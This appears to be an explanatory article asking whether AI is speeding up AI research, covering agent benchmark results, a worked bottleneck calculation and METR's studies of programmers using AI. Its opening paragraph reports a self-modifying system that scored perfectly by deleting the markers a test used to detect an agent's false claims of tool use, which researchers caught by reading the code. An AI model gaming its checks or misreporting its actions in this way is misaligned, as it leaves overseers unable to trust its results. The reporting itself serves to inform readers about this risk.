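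One danger of letting a system replace its own code is that it may defeat the tests meant to check it. Zhang, Clune and colleagues asked their system to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools when it had not. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers their test used to detect false claims. The researchers noticed because they could read the code and its history.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

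Agents can now do a substantial part of the engineering. Besides the Kaggle contests, Brilliantov and colleagues tested Malena on 40 open research tasks from the NatureBench benchmark. It beat the best published result on about 27 per cent of them with Kimi K3 and about 22 per cent with GLM 5.2. These figures use whichever of its entries scored best on the hidden test, which a researcher working on a new problem couldn't consult. In the Kaggle contests, most of the progress came in the first five to ten hours of a 24-hour run.

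Tasks like these come with a question, data and a way to score the answer. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose that programming takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes

0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68

of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.7.

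Measurements of programmers at work have been less impressive than the benchmarks. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed at random on about half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.
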